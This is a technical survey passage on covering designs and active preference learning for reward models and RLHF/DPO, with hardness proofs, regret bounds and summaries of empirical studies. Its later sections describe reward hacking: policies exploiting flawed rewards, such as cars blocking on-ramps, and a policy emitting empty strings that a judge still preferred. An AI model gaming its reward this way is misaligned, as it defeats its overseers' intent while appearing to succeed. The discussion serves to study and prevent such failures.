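Any graph with n vertices can be turned into a chain of n states, one for each vertex. The system visits the states in order regardless of its actions, and in each state i it chooses an action aᵢ of +1 or −1. Each edge has one feature. For an edge between vertices i and j, with i before j, the feature equals aᵢ in state i, −aⱼ in state j, and zero in all other states.

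Over a whole episode, this feature adds up to aᵢ − aⱼ. That is 0 if the two actions are the same and 2 or −2 if they differ. The squared length of the summed features is therefore

‖φ(π)‖² = Σ (aᵢ − aⱼ)² = 4 × (number of edges between the groups),

where the sum runs over all edges, and the groups are the states with action +1 and those with action −1.

In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can run between the groups. If the policy chooses +1 in the first state and −1 in the other two, the summed features are 2, 2 and 0, with a squared length of 8. If it chooses the same action everywhere, the squared length is 0.

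Randomizing the actions can't produce a larger value than the best deterministic policy. A random policy's expected features are an average of those of deterministic policies, and the squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths. So when the design matrix is the identity, an algorithm that finds the policy with the largest prediction variance also solves MAX-CUT.

The same construction applies to the method of Zhan and colleagues, which searches for two policies in each round. Its matrix starts as a multiple of the identity, so the first search is for the two policies whose vectors φ(π) are furthest apart. Reversing every action turns φ(π) into −φ(π), so a policy with the longest φ(π) and its reverse form such a pair. Their squared distance is 16 times the maximum cut, or 32 for the triangle. The search can therefore be NP-hard from the first round, even when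 the transitions are known, nothing is random, and each state has only two actions.

### How close can an efficient search get?

For any design matrix, an efficient algorithm can find a policy for chains like this one whose variance is at least 2/π (about 64%) of the maximum. The result comes from Nesterov. *Computing Experiment-Constrained D-Optimal Designs* (Pillai, Ponte and colleagues, 2024) applies it to experiments with many on-off settings. Twenty settings give about a million possible experiments, and each additional setting doubles the number.

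Pillai and colleagues also prove that if the features include products of two settings, it is NP-hard to find a candidate with more than half of the largest vᵀGv. Here v is the candidate's feature vector and G plays the role of the inverse design matrix. The proof starts from a list of equations, each requiring either an odd or an even number of three given settings to be on. It constructs G so that vᵀGv equals the number of equations the candidate's settings satisfy. Random settings satisfy half of the equations on average, and an earlier result shows that finding settings that do better is NP-hard in general.

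The theorem concerns the search for one new candidate. Approximating the best D-optimal design may be easier, since another method might reach a good design without this search. For policies, a product feature appears when people judge two choices jointly, such as whether a robot both picked up a parcel and later delivered it. The additive features in the MAX-CUT chain don't include such products.

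An approximate search can also weaken the guarantee for the whole design. Pillai and colleagues analyze a local search that repeatedly swaps one experiment for another. If the method for finding each swap is accurate only to within a factor of 2/π, their bound guarantees about 13% of the optimal d-th root of the determinant with ten labels per feature, and 1.7% with 100. In practice they avoid this loss by finding each swap exactly with integer programming, whose running time can grow exponentially.

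### Computing the regret itself

After labelling, choosing a policy for a single learned reward function is ordinary planning. Choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value (the maximin rule) is also tractable when the possible rewards form a convex set that a program can optimize over, because a policy's worst-case value is a concave function of its occupancy measure.

Minimax regret is harder because it compares each policy with the best alternative. *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)* (Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard. Xu and Mannor's setting has uncertain rewards, so the problem is hard even when the dynamics are known.

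With linear rewards, the difficulty is closely related to the search for poorly covered policies. Suppose the labels show that the true weights θ lie in the ellipsoid (θ − θ̂)ᵀS(θ − θ̂) ≤ β², where θ̂ is the estimate. The maximum regret of a policy π is then

MR(π) = max over π′ of [⟨θ̂, φ(π′) − φ(π)⟩ + β · √v(φ(π′) − φ(π))].

The first term is an ordinary planning objective. The second is the square root of the prediction variance for the difference between the two policies.

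The MAX-CUT chain shows that computing a policy's maximum regret can be NP-hard even when the policy is easy to find. Let θ̂ be zero and S the identity. A policy that flips a fair coin in each state has average features of zero, so its maximum regret is 2β times the square root of the maximum cut, or about 2.83β for the triangle. No policy has a lower maximum regret, because every competing policy has a reverse with the opposite average features. A team can therefore find the minimax policy easily, but would have to solve MAX-CUT to learn its maximum regret and decide whether to stop labelling.

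Regan and Boutilier's integer program is exact but doesn't scale well. Ahmed and colleagues instead draw a finite sample of possible models and look for a policy with low maximum regret on the sample. Their approach allows both transitions and rewards to be uncertain, and the uncertainties in different states can depend on one another. In tests on inventory control and disaster rescue, minimizing a simpler substitute for regret worked better than directly approximating the regret problem. The best substitute was one-step regret, which considers changing the policy at only one time step.

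A policy's maximum regret over a sample of models can't exceed its maximum over all possible models, and it may be much lower. The method can find a good policy, but low regret on the sample doesn't prove that the true regret is low.

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* gives a dynamic programming method for tasks that end at a goal, and shows that the method finds an exact solution for minimizing maximum regret when the uncertainties are independent. Linear reward models don't have this independence, because one unknown weight affects the reward in every state with the corresponding feature.

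### Designs from a planning oracle

A planning oracle can maximize linear functions of φ(π), but not the length of φ(π). It is still enough to find a design that covers every policy, though usually not the best such design.

The design uses d policies with features φ₁, …, φ_d, chosen so that every other policy's features are a weighted sum c₁φ₁ + … + c_dφ_d with all weights between −1 and 1. Such a set is called a barycentric spanner. If each of the d policies gets an equal share of the labels, S = (1/d)·Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ, and the prediction variance of any policy is

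v(φ(π)) = d · (c₁² + … + c_d²) ≤ d².

A G-optimal design has a worst-case variance of d, so the spanner needs up to d times as many labels to reach the same accuracy.

An algorithm can find an approximate spanner by replacing one policy at a time. The vectors φ₁, …, φ_d form the columns of a matrix. The determinant is a linear function of any one column when the others are fixed, so the coefficients of that function can serve as reward weights. Two calls to the planning oracle, one with these weights and one with their signs reversed, find the replacement that makes the determinant largest in absolute value.

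The program makes the replacement if it more than doubles the determinant's absolute value, and stops when no replacement does. By Cramer's rule, the weight cᵢ of any policy equals the determinant with that policy in column i, divided by the current determinant. So when the program stops, every weight is at most 2 in absolute value, and the worst variance is at most 4d².

Landolt and colleagues cite a result by Hazan and Karnin with the same dependence on d. It needs on the order of d²·log d calls to the oracle. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,200 calls for 20 features and about 4 million for 768. Making 1,200 calls is feasible in a fast simulator, but 4 million is far out of reach if every call means training a language model.

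The triangle shows why the extra labels are needed. Its summed features span only two dimensions, so the lowest possible worst-case variance is 2. One policy separates the first vertex from the others and has features (2, 2, 0). Another separates the second vertex and has features (−2, 0, 2). These two policies form a spanner. The policy that separates the third vertex has features (0, 2, 2), which is their sum. If each spanner policy gets half of the labels, the third policy's variance is 4. Splitting the labels equally among all three policies lowers the worst-case variance to 2.

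With 20 features, noise of variance 1 and a regret tolerance of 0.2, the earlier calculation gives about 40,000 labels for a G-optimal design over all policies, up to 800,000 for an exact spanner and up to 3.2 million for the approximate one. A spanner needs fewer labels if every policy's features are a weighted average of the spanner's, because the squared weights then add up to at most one and the worst variance is only d.

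A team can often reduce the variance by also using policies it finds along the way. It can compute a G-optimal design for these policies and divide the labels equally between that design and the spanner. Giving each design half the labels at most doubles its variances, so the variance is at most 2d for the policies found and at most twice the spanner's bound for all others.

The planning oracle can also check a design approximately. Once the features are rescaled so that S becomes the identity, the oracle can find the policies with the largest and smallest expected values of each feature in 2d calls. At least one of these policies has 1/d or more of the largest variance. Summing the largest squared value of each feature gives an upper bound on every policy's variance. For the triangle, S is already the identity and each edge contributes 4, so the upper bound is 12, while the true maximum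 is 8.

### The price of randomized exploration

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use random reward weights, which also avoids the hard search but adds the extra factor of d to the number of labels required.

Efroni and colleagues had already found that avoiding the hard search requires more feedback when people score whole trajectories. With S states, A actions, H steps and known transitions, their bound on cumulative regret after K episodes is, ignoring logarithms, of order SA·H·√K for the algorithm with the hard search and (SA)^(3/2)·H·√K for the randomized algorithm. By these bounds, the extra factor of √(SA) means that the randomized algorithm needs SA times as many episodes, each with one score, to reach the same average regret. With ten states and five actions, it needs 50 times as many scores.

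The randomized method can also be slow despite its polynomial running time. Drawing the random reward takes on the order of (SA)³ operations, or 10¹² for 1,000 states and ten actions. Efroni and colleagues reduce the average computation by updating the matrix only when its determinant has grown by a set factor, which hardly changes the regret bound.

These figures compare the guarantees proved so far, so they don't show that every efficient algorithm must use more labels. Efroni and colleagues ask whether the structure of occupancy measures could remove the extra factor. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues mention a 2025 result that removes it for some linear bandits, but the result's assumptions don't directly fit learning from trajectory comparisons.

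### When the search is easier

The MAX-CUT construction needs one feature for each edge, so the number of features grows with the graph. When the number of features is small and fixed, the search for the least-covered policy is tractable. The length of a vector equals its largest projection onto any direction, and maximizing the projection onto a given direction is a planning problem. With two features, 16 planning runs, one for each of eight evenly spaced directions and their opposites, find at least 96% of the largest variance. The number of directions grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is impractical for 768 features.

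Replacing the set of all policies with a list makes the problem tractable for any number of features. The list might contain earlier versions of the policy, policies trained on different plausible rewards, or recorded trajectories. The guarantee then covers the list and mixtures of its members, but not new kinds of behaviour that the optimizer finds later.

When the number of state-action pairs is manageable, a team can instead use the covering design from the section on coverage, which replaces the hard search with an ordinary planning problem for each pair. The drawback is that the bound on the number of labels grows with coverability rather than the number of features.

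Even when the search is NP-hard in general, many individual problems may be easy. Lau and Zhou study this for A-optimality, which minimizes the average variance of the estimated weights. Fedorov's exchange method can get stuck on arbitrarily bad selections under this criterion, but they prove that it works well if some nearly optimal design measures all directions about equally well. They suggest that practical problems may often satisfy this condition. The number of labels the method needs grows with the square root of the ratio between the best-measured and worst-measured directions. The result doesn't extend to E-optimality, where the plain exchange method can fail even when this ratio is small.

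The MAX-CUT chain itself is easy to cover, although its least-covered policy under the identity matrix is hard to find. Suppose the team collects labels on trajectories in which every action is a fair coin flip. In a connected graph, the resulting prediction variance of a deterministic policy is

n − (a₁ + … + a_n)²/n,

which is never more than n. The features span n − 1 dimensions, so the best possible worst variance is n − 1. For a graph with 100 vertices, random actions therefore need at most about 1% more labels than the optimal design. In the triangle, the worst variance is 8/3, compared with 2 for the optimal design and 4 for the spanner. Here we can prove good coverage without searching for the worst policy, because the formula covers all policies at once.

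In most real problems no such formula exists, but a team can always estimate the prediction variance of the policy the optimizer returns, just by running it and averaging its features. If the variance is high, the team can label that policy's behaviour and fit the reward again, which guards against choosing a policy because its reward is overestimated. It doesn't show whether the labels have led the model to underestimate a better policy that the optimizer didn't return.

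## How does active preference learning in practice compare?

Teams that train robots and language models rarely compute a design over policies. They score candidate comparisons with a quick rule, label the highest-scoring ones, refit the model and repeat. Most of these rules resemble optimal designs, but each lacks something the regret guarantees require.

### How working systems pick a query

A common method is to train several reward models on the same labels and collect feedback on the comparison where they disagree most. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use a low-compute ensemble of several small networks on top of one frozen language model. The average of the networks' outputs is the estimated reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. A regret guarantee needs an error margin that holds with a known probability, and the spread of an ensemble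 doesn't provide one. All the networks use the same frozen features, so if those features don't distinguish two responses, every network gives both the same score, however different their true rewards are.

Volume removal comes from robotics, where the reward is usually a weighted sum of a few trajectory features. The program keeps a large sample of weight vectors and picks the comparison whose less useful answer removes as much of the sample as possible. If people never make mistakes, the ideal question splits the sample in half. With noisy answers, the program multiplies each vector's weight by the probability of the received answer under that vector. The rule can then favor a question that reveals nothing. Two identical trajectories each have a 50% chance of winning under every weight vector, so either answer removes half of the total weight, which is the highest possible score.

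Information gain avoids this flaw. It measures how much an answer should reduce the entropy of the beliefs about the weights:

gain = H(average predicted answer) − average of H(answer predicted by each weight vector),

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer. For two identical trajectories, both terms are one bit and the gain is zero.

Both rules measure uncertainty about the weights but not how much regret a mistake would cause. In the earlier factory example, the penalty w was equally likely to be 0, 1 or 3. With error-free answers, each of the three possible comparisons separates one value of w from the other two, so volume removal and information gain rate all three equally. Selecting queries by maximum regret favours the comparison between the long and short routes.

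Uncertainty sampling always selects the comparison that the model predicts is closest to a tie, so it does not account for coverage. A near-tie keeps a high score even after a hundred labels, and the method never collects a label for a comparison that the model predicts with unwarranted confidence.

For language models, the method closest to the theory is D-optimal selection on last-layer features. A reward model's final layer multiplies a feature vector by a weight vector, so a team can treat that layer as the linear model and everything before it as fixed. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, choose the batch of comparisons that maximizes the determinant of the Fisher information, using the current model to estimate the logistic weights. They also note that when beliefs about the weight vector are normally distributed, their entropy depends only on the determinant of the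 covariance matrix, so minimizing entropy, which maximizes information gain, is D-optimal design.

Shen and colleagues retrain the whole reward network after each batch, so their method drops the assumption of fixed features. They prefer D-optimality to G-optimality partly because it doesn't require a list of the responses whose rewards matter. The regret guarantee covers exactly the responses on such a list, so omitting the list makes the method easier to use but removes the guarantee.

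Choosing a whole batch at once also requires a shortcut. Shen and colleagues start from the design that labels every candidate, compute how much the determinant depends on each one, and take the candidates with the largest effect. If a pool has 990 copies of one comparison and ten copies of another that shares no features with it, the ten rare copies have the largest effect, so a batch of ten contains only those. A version that adds the information from earlier batches can correct the imbalance in the next round.

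### Gains in reward-model accuracy

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using features from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the methods selected 125 to 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 candidates. An existing reward model, rather than people, labeled the comparisons. The researchers then tested how well the trained reward models ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good the top-ranked response was.

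The two D-optimal methods did best on both measures and varied least over five runs. Smaller batches worked better, probably because the logistic weights and features were more up to date. Comparing responses to different prompts improved every method, and helped uncertainty sampling most. These gains are in the reward model, and no policy was trained, though the second measure comes closer to regret because it scores the response that the model picks.

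*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same design to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper treats the policy as log-linear, so the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its last-layer features. With d features and n labels, the largest error in the policy's log-odds between the two responses in any listed pair is then of order d/√n.

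This is not yet a regret bound, because a language model gives most of its probability to responses outside the listed pairs, which the theorem doesn't constrain. The proof also assumes that a comparison the team has already labelled never remains much more uncertain than the best one still available. Each prompt can get only one label, so a single comparison with an unusual feature can break this assumption. Its uncertainty stops falling after that label, while the uncertainty of all the others keeps falling. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare kinds of response, which a covering design is meant to protect.

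Kveton and colleagues saw the clearest gains with simulated preferences. They turned a dataset of labelled images into 65,536 comparisons with 384 features and generated the answers from a fitted logistic model. With fewer than 8,192 comparisons, one version of the method reached the same largest error as random selection with 32,768. But that version fits a model to all 65,536 answers before picking a subset to train on, so it saves computation but still needs every label. The version that collects labels as it goes was never worse than random selection or the two other baselines on the largest error, and it beat all three on every measure at larger budgets.

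Kveton and colleagues also tested the method on 5,000 prompts from Nectar, whose rankings come from GPT-4, with Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 as the policies. Selection made the policies more confident in the preferred responses, but it was less clear whether they ordered more pairs correctly. The researchers suggest that many of the responses were of similar quality. They calculated this accuracy on the same pool from which the method chose its labels, and they didn't evaluate any text the trained policies wrote.

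Zhao and Jun's greedy rule also improved a reward model, but they do not establish how much a better reward model improves the policy trained on it.

### Gains in the final policy

Melikidze and colleagues measured both. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, a standard collection, 30 open models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two, and a large language model judged them. The researchers then used the resulting comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gain over the starting model. The policy column averages four benchmarks (mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general chat), and the last column uses a benchmark for reward models. The team regards differences of at least 0.008 in the policy column and 0.02 in the last column as significant.

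| How the rule picks two responses | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that could each be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst after the judge scores all 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

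The rule closest to an optimal design, which picks the most uncertain comparison, produced a reward model about as good as random selection did, but a clearly worse policy. Rules that favored comparisons with a large gap in quality improved both. With 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, they produced better policies than random selection did with 60,000. Reward models needed far more data, leveling off at about 40,000 comparisons.

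DPO can learn from a comparison even when the label is predictable, because it also trains on the text of the two responses, making the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The theory of comparisons, in which a question with an obvious answer reveals little, concerns estimating a reward, so this result need not contradict it. The contrast within the pair appears to matter as well as the quality of the winner, since the rule that picks two potentially best responses also supplies good text, but its policy gained only 0.023.

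The last row of the table is a reason to be cautious about the policy benchmarks. That method uses no labels and assumes that the larger model wrote the better response, yet it gave the highest average policy score. Much of its gain came from the chat benchmark, which also accounts for about half of the gain from pairing the likely best response with the likely worst. That pairing rule still beats random selection when the chat benchmark is excluded, 0.083 to 0.036. The method without labels did much worse with two other training algorithms, while the two gap-seeking rules stayed among the best.

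The experiment can't show whether a better reward model leads to a better policy, because the policies never used the reward models. Data chosen for uncertainty might do better in a pipeline that fits a reward first and then optimizes against it. Each prompt also received exactly one comparison, so the rules could change which responses were compared but not how many labels went to difficult or unusual prompts.

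In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) report a null result when the policy keeps generating new responses during training. Their active method first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then picks the pairs among those with the largest gap in implicit reward, which DPO infers from how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference model does. They trained four models with at most 7 billion parameters, used reward models or versions of GPT-5 as judges, and ran most settings three times.

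With a strong open reward model as the judge, active and random selection gave similar results on harmlessness. Policies trained with active selection beat the starting model in 73% of comparisons for Llama 3.2, 62% for Qwen3, and 73% for Gemma. With random selection, the rates were 77%, 61%, and 74%. The next table shows the harmlessness results with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The last two columns give the change in average accuracy on seven general benchmarks, in percentage points.

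| Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmarks, random | Benchmarks, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86% | 79% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 69% | 65% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

Random selection won more often according to the judge, while active selection preserved slightly more general ability. Each cycle of querying and updating took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time matters here because AI labels are cheap. Active selection didn't reduce the number of labels needed in these tests. If it did, three more minutes of computing per cycle would be a small expense for a team paying people to provide labels.

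Oh's and Melikidze's teams both tried to find pairs with large gaps but got opposite results. The most likely reason is that their responses came from different pools. Thirty models of different sizes give the rule a wide range of quality to select from, while samples from a single policy tend to resemble each other. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule on two datasets, so their result doesn't rule out gains from methods that aim for diversity. Lin et al. (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, use the language model being trained as the reward model for selection, which avoids the linear assumption, and report better results than existing methods across several models and datasets.

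Earlier evidence was also more favourable. Das and colleagues report that their method, which collects preferences for the most uncertain prompts, did better than existing methods on practical datasets. Neither Melikidze's team nor Oh's collected new human judgments, so their results don't show how well selection works when annotators make mistakes or disagree.

### What replaces coverage

Practical systems have other ways to limit the damage from an inaccurate reward. Let V̂ be the value of a policy under the learned reward, π* the best policy and π̂ the one that the optimizer returns. Then

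regret = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle term is never positive because π̂ has the highest learned value. Regret therefore comes from underrating the best policy (the first term) or overrating the chosen one (the last term).

Labelling the current policy's outputs reduces the last term, and the team doesn't have to predict where the optimizer will go. But these labels can't correct the first term if the current policy never produces what the best policy would.

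Pessimism removes the last term without new labels. If the lowered reward estimates never exceed the true rewards, that term can't be positive, so the labels only have to cover the best policy. A team can lower the estimates by subtracting a multiple of an ensemble's standard deviation from its average. The lowered estimates aren't guaranteed to stay below the true rewards, and they are most likely to exceed them where all the networks share the same mistake.

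A KL penalty instead keeps the policy close to a reference model, whose outputs the team can sample and label. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the penalty is usually used because an unrestricted policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty causes regret even when the reward model is perfect. In the three-action example, if the reference policy picks A, B and C equally often and η = 1, the penalized optimum still picks C 16% of the time and has a regret of about 0.20. Weakening the penalty to η = 5 reduces the regret to 0.04. Zhao and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces the number of labels needed for a small error ε from order 1/ε² to 1/ε, but they measure error relative to this penalized optimum, so their error excludes the regret caused by the penalty itself.

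The right strength depends on the accuracy of the reward model. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, bound the regret of a policy that, with enough samples, approaches the penalized optimum. Up to a constant factor and a sampling error, the bound is

C/η + η·MSE + √(C · MSE).

MSE is the mean squared reward error on the reference model's responses. C measures how much more likely the comparison policy's responses are, on average, under that policy than under the reference model. The first term of the bound is the regret from the penalty, and the second is the regret from optimizing against reward errors. They balance at η = √(C/MSE). If C is 2 and the root-mean-square error is 0.35, η is about 4, and halving that error doubles η. Better labels therefore justify a weaker penalty. The bound assumes normally distributed errors, and in practice a team knows neither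 C nor the true error.

### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to stay close to a base model is to leave it unchanged. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the model and returns the one with the highest learned reward. It can return a response only if the model produced it in one of the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the response's ordinary probability. So, for every response y and every reward model,

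π_n(y) ≤ n · π₀(y),

where π₀ is the base model and π_n the best-of-n policy. Jain and colleagues derive an exact formula for a version with noise added to the scores, from which the same limit follows.

Multiplying both sides by the squared error of the reward and adding up over all responses gives

Σ π_n(y)·e(y)² ≤ n · Σ π₀(y)·e(y)².

The mean squared error on the selected responses is therefore at most n times the error on ordinary ones, so the root-mean-square error is at most √n times as large. An unrestricted policy could raise the probability of the 100-token response in the section on coverage by a factor of 10³⁰, while best-of-16 can raise it by a factor of at most 16.

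On average, best-of-n loses at most √(2n · MSE) compared with perfect selection from the same draws, where MSE is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's ordinary responses. To see why, let y° be the response with the highest true reward among the n draws, ŷ the one with the highest predicted reward, and e(y) the predicted reward minus the true reward. The loss r(y°) − r(ŷ) is then at most e(ŷ) − e(y°). If y° and ŷ are different draws, the square of this difference is at most twice the sum of all n squared errors, and averaging gives the bound. With n = 16, an MSE below 0.00125 guarantees an average loss of at most 0.2.

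The factor of √n is nearly reached when errors are rare and large. In the simplified judge model from the section on coverage, 1% of outputs are bad and the judge overrates each by 1.5, so its root-mean-square error is 0.15. Best-of-16 returns a bad output whenever at least one appears among the 16, which happens 15% of the time. The judge's root-mean-square error on the returned outputs is therefore 0.58, which is 3.9 times as high, and the limit is √16 = 4. With n = 100, a bad output is returned 63% of the time.

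Normally distributed errors do less harm. If all responses are equally good, the selected response is overrated by about 2.5 standard deviations with n = 100 and 3.2 with n = 1,000, far below √n. So an average error that looks acceptable on ordinary samples can be much more dangerous when it comes from a few badly overrated responses.

A small n also limits how much the policy can improve. If one response in 1,000 is excellent, best-of-16 finds one less than 2% of the time, even with a perfect reward model. But Jain and colleagues found that best-of-n got worse beyond a certain number of samples in tests on mathematics and general-knowledge questions, with two language models and four reward models.

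According to Jain and colleagues, Huang and colleagues proved that no method restricted to sampling and scoring can always keep regret below ¼·√(C · MSE), and gave a pessimistic method that matches this limit up to a constant. The method raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its learned reward exceeds a threshold, and gives responses below the threshold zero probability. An ordinary KL penalty instead raises probability exponentially with the learned reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, the pessimistic method can multiply a response's probability by at most 11, compared with about 22,000 for the KL penalty, so overrated responses gain much less probability.

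### Repairing a flawed reward

Teams often already have a hand-written reward function that is right about most behaviour but badly wrong in a few places. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep this function and learn a correction to add to it. In one of their examples, a reward for average traffic speed could lead self-driving cars to block highway on-ramps.

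Their method computes the best policy for the current reward and runs it alongside a reference policy, such as a simple heuristic or an earlier system. People compare trajectories from the two. The method then refits the correction to all the comparisons so far, and the cycle repeats. People therefore label whatever behaviour the flawed reward currently encourages.

A comparison alone doesn't determine how to repair the reward. If the hand-written function ranks the wrong trajectory first, the method could lower that trajectory's reward or raise the other's. Suppose the function gives trajectories A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.9 and 1.5, but C's true reward is 0. A person who compares A with C prefers A. Raising A above 1.5 would match that preference but leave C ranked above B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add penalties that discourage changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, so the method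 tends to lower C instead. Other penalties discourage changes where the hand-written function already matched the person's preferences. Both kinds of penalty fade over time, in case the hand-written function is wrong in some other way.

This way of choosing queries can miss good behaviour that the hand-written reward function underrates. For example, if the function gives A only 0.5, the optimizer picks B. If the reference policy picks C, people compare B with C and their answers agree with the function, so nobody ever sees A. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore include an optional fallback, which keeps track of all policies that could still be optimal and finds the two whose expected features differ most in poorly measured directions. If the usual pair is much less informative than these two policies, the method runs these two instead.

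With this fallback, they prove that cumulative regret grows no faster, up to constants, than it does for an earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues that learns the reward from scratch. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and trajectory rewards that are linear in known features. The guarantee holds even when the starting reward is bad, but the theorem doesn't show that a good one reduces the number of labels needed. The fallback also requires a search over pairs of policies, which is computationally hard in general.

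The evidence that repair saves labels comes from simulated tasks that other researchers designed to provoke reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the written reward while defeating its purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that repair matched or beat every alternative and needed substantially fewer preferences to reach good policies. A Bradley-Terry model generated those preferences, so here too the only errors in the labels were random noise.

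### Rare failures and average scores

The case for designs is that they prevent rare failures, which ordinary tests seldom catch. If a policy fails on one prompt in 1,000, a benchmark of 500 prompts has a 61% chance of missing the failure. None of the four benchmarks that Melikidze and colleagues used tests for rare, very bad responses, so a selection method that prevented them would not have scored higher for doing so.

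An average over training runs can also hide failures. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B for harmlessness with a safety reward model as the judge, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9. Three runs would give those figures if one lost about 30 points and the other two barely changed. With active selection, accuracy stayed the same and hardly varied. In one training run with this model and judge, every sampled response was eventually an empty string, yet the judge still preferred the policy to the starting model more than 70% of the time. These results support covering designs only indirectly, because the active rule wasn't designed for coverage and the collapses didn't occur with stronger judges. The trivia experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues gives more direct support, since a covering design prevented a failure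 that the same number of ordinary labels did not.

Heuristics have the advantage in large networks whose features keep changing. A design matrix for 4,096 last-layer features has about 17 million entries, which is easy to store, but one for all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model would have about 5 × 10¹⁹. Even with last-layer features, Kveton and colleagues save time by considering only 256 randomly chosen candidates for each query, which could easily leave out a rare one. Shen and colleagues can retrain their small reward network on 10,000 labels in a few minutes, so their method, unlike a design computed at the start, can use new features for every batch.

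A team can combine the two approaches by giving half of the labels to a covering design and using a heuristic to place the other half as the policy changes. Compared with giving the covering design all the labels, this at most doubles its prediction variances, as long as the features stay fixed.
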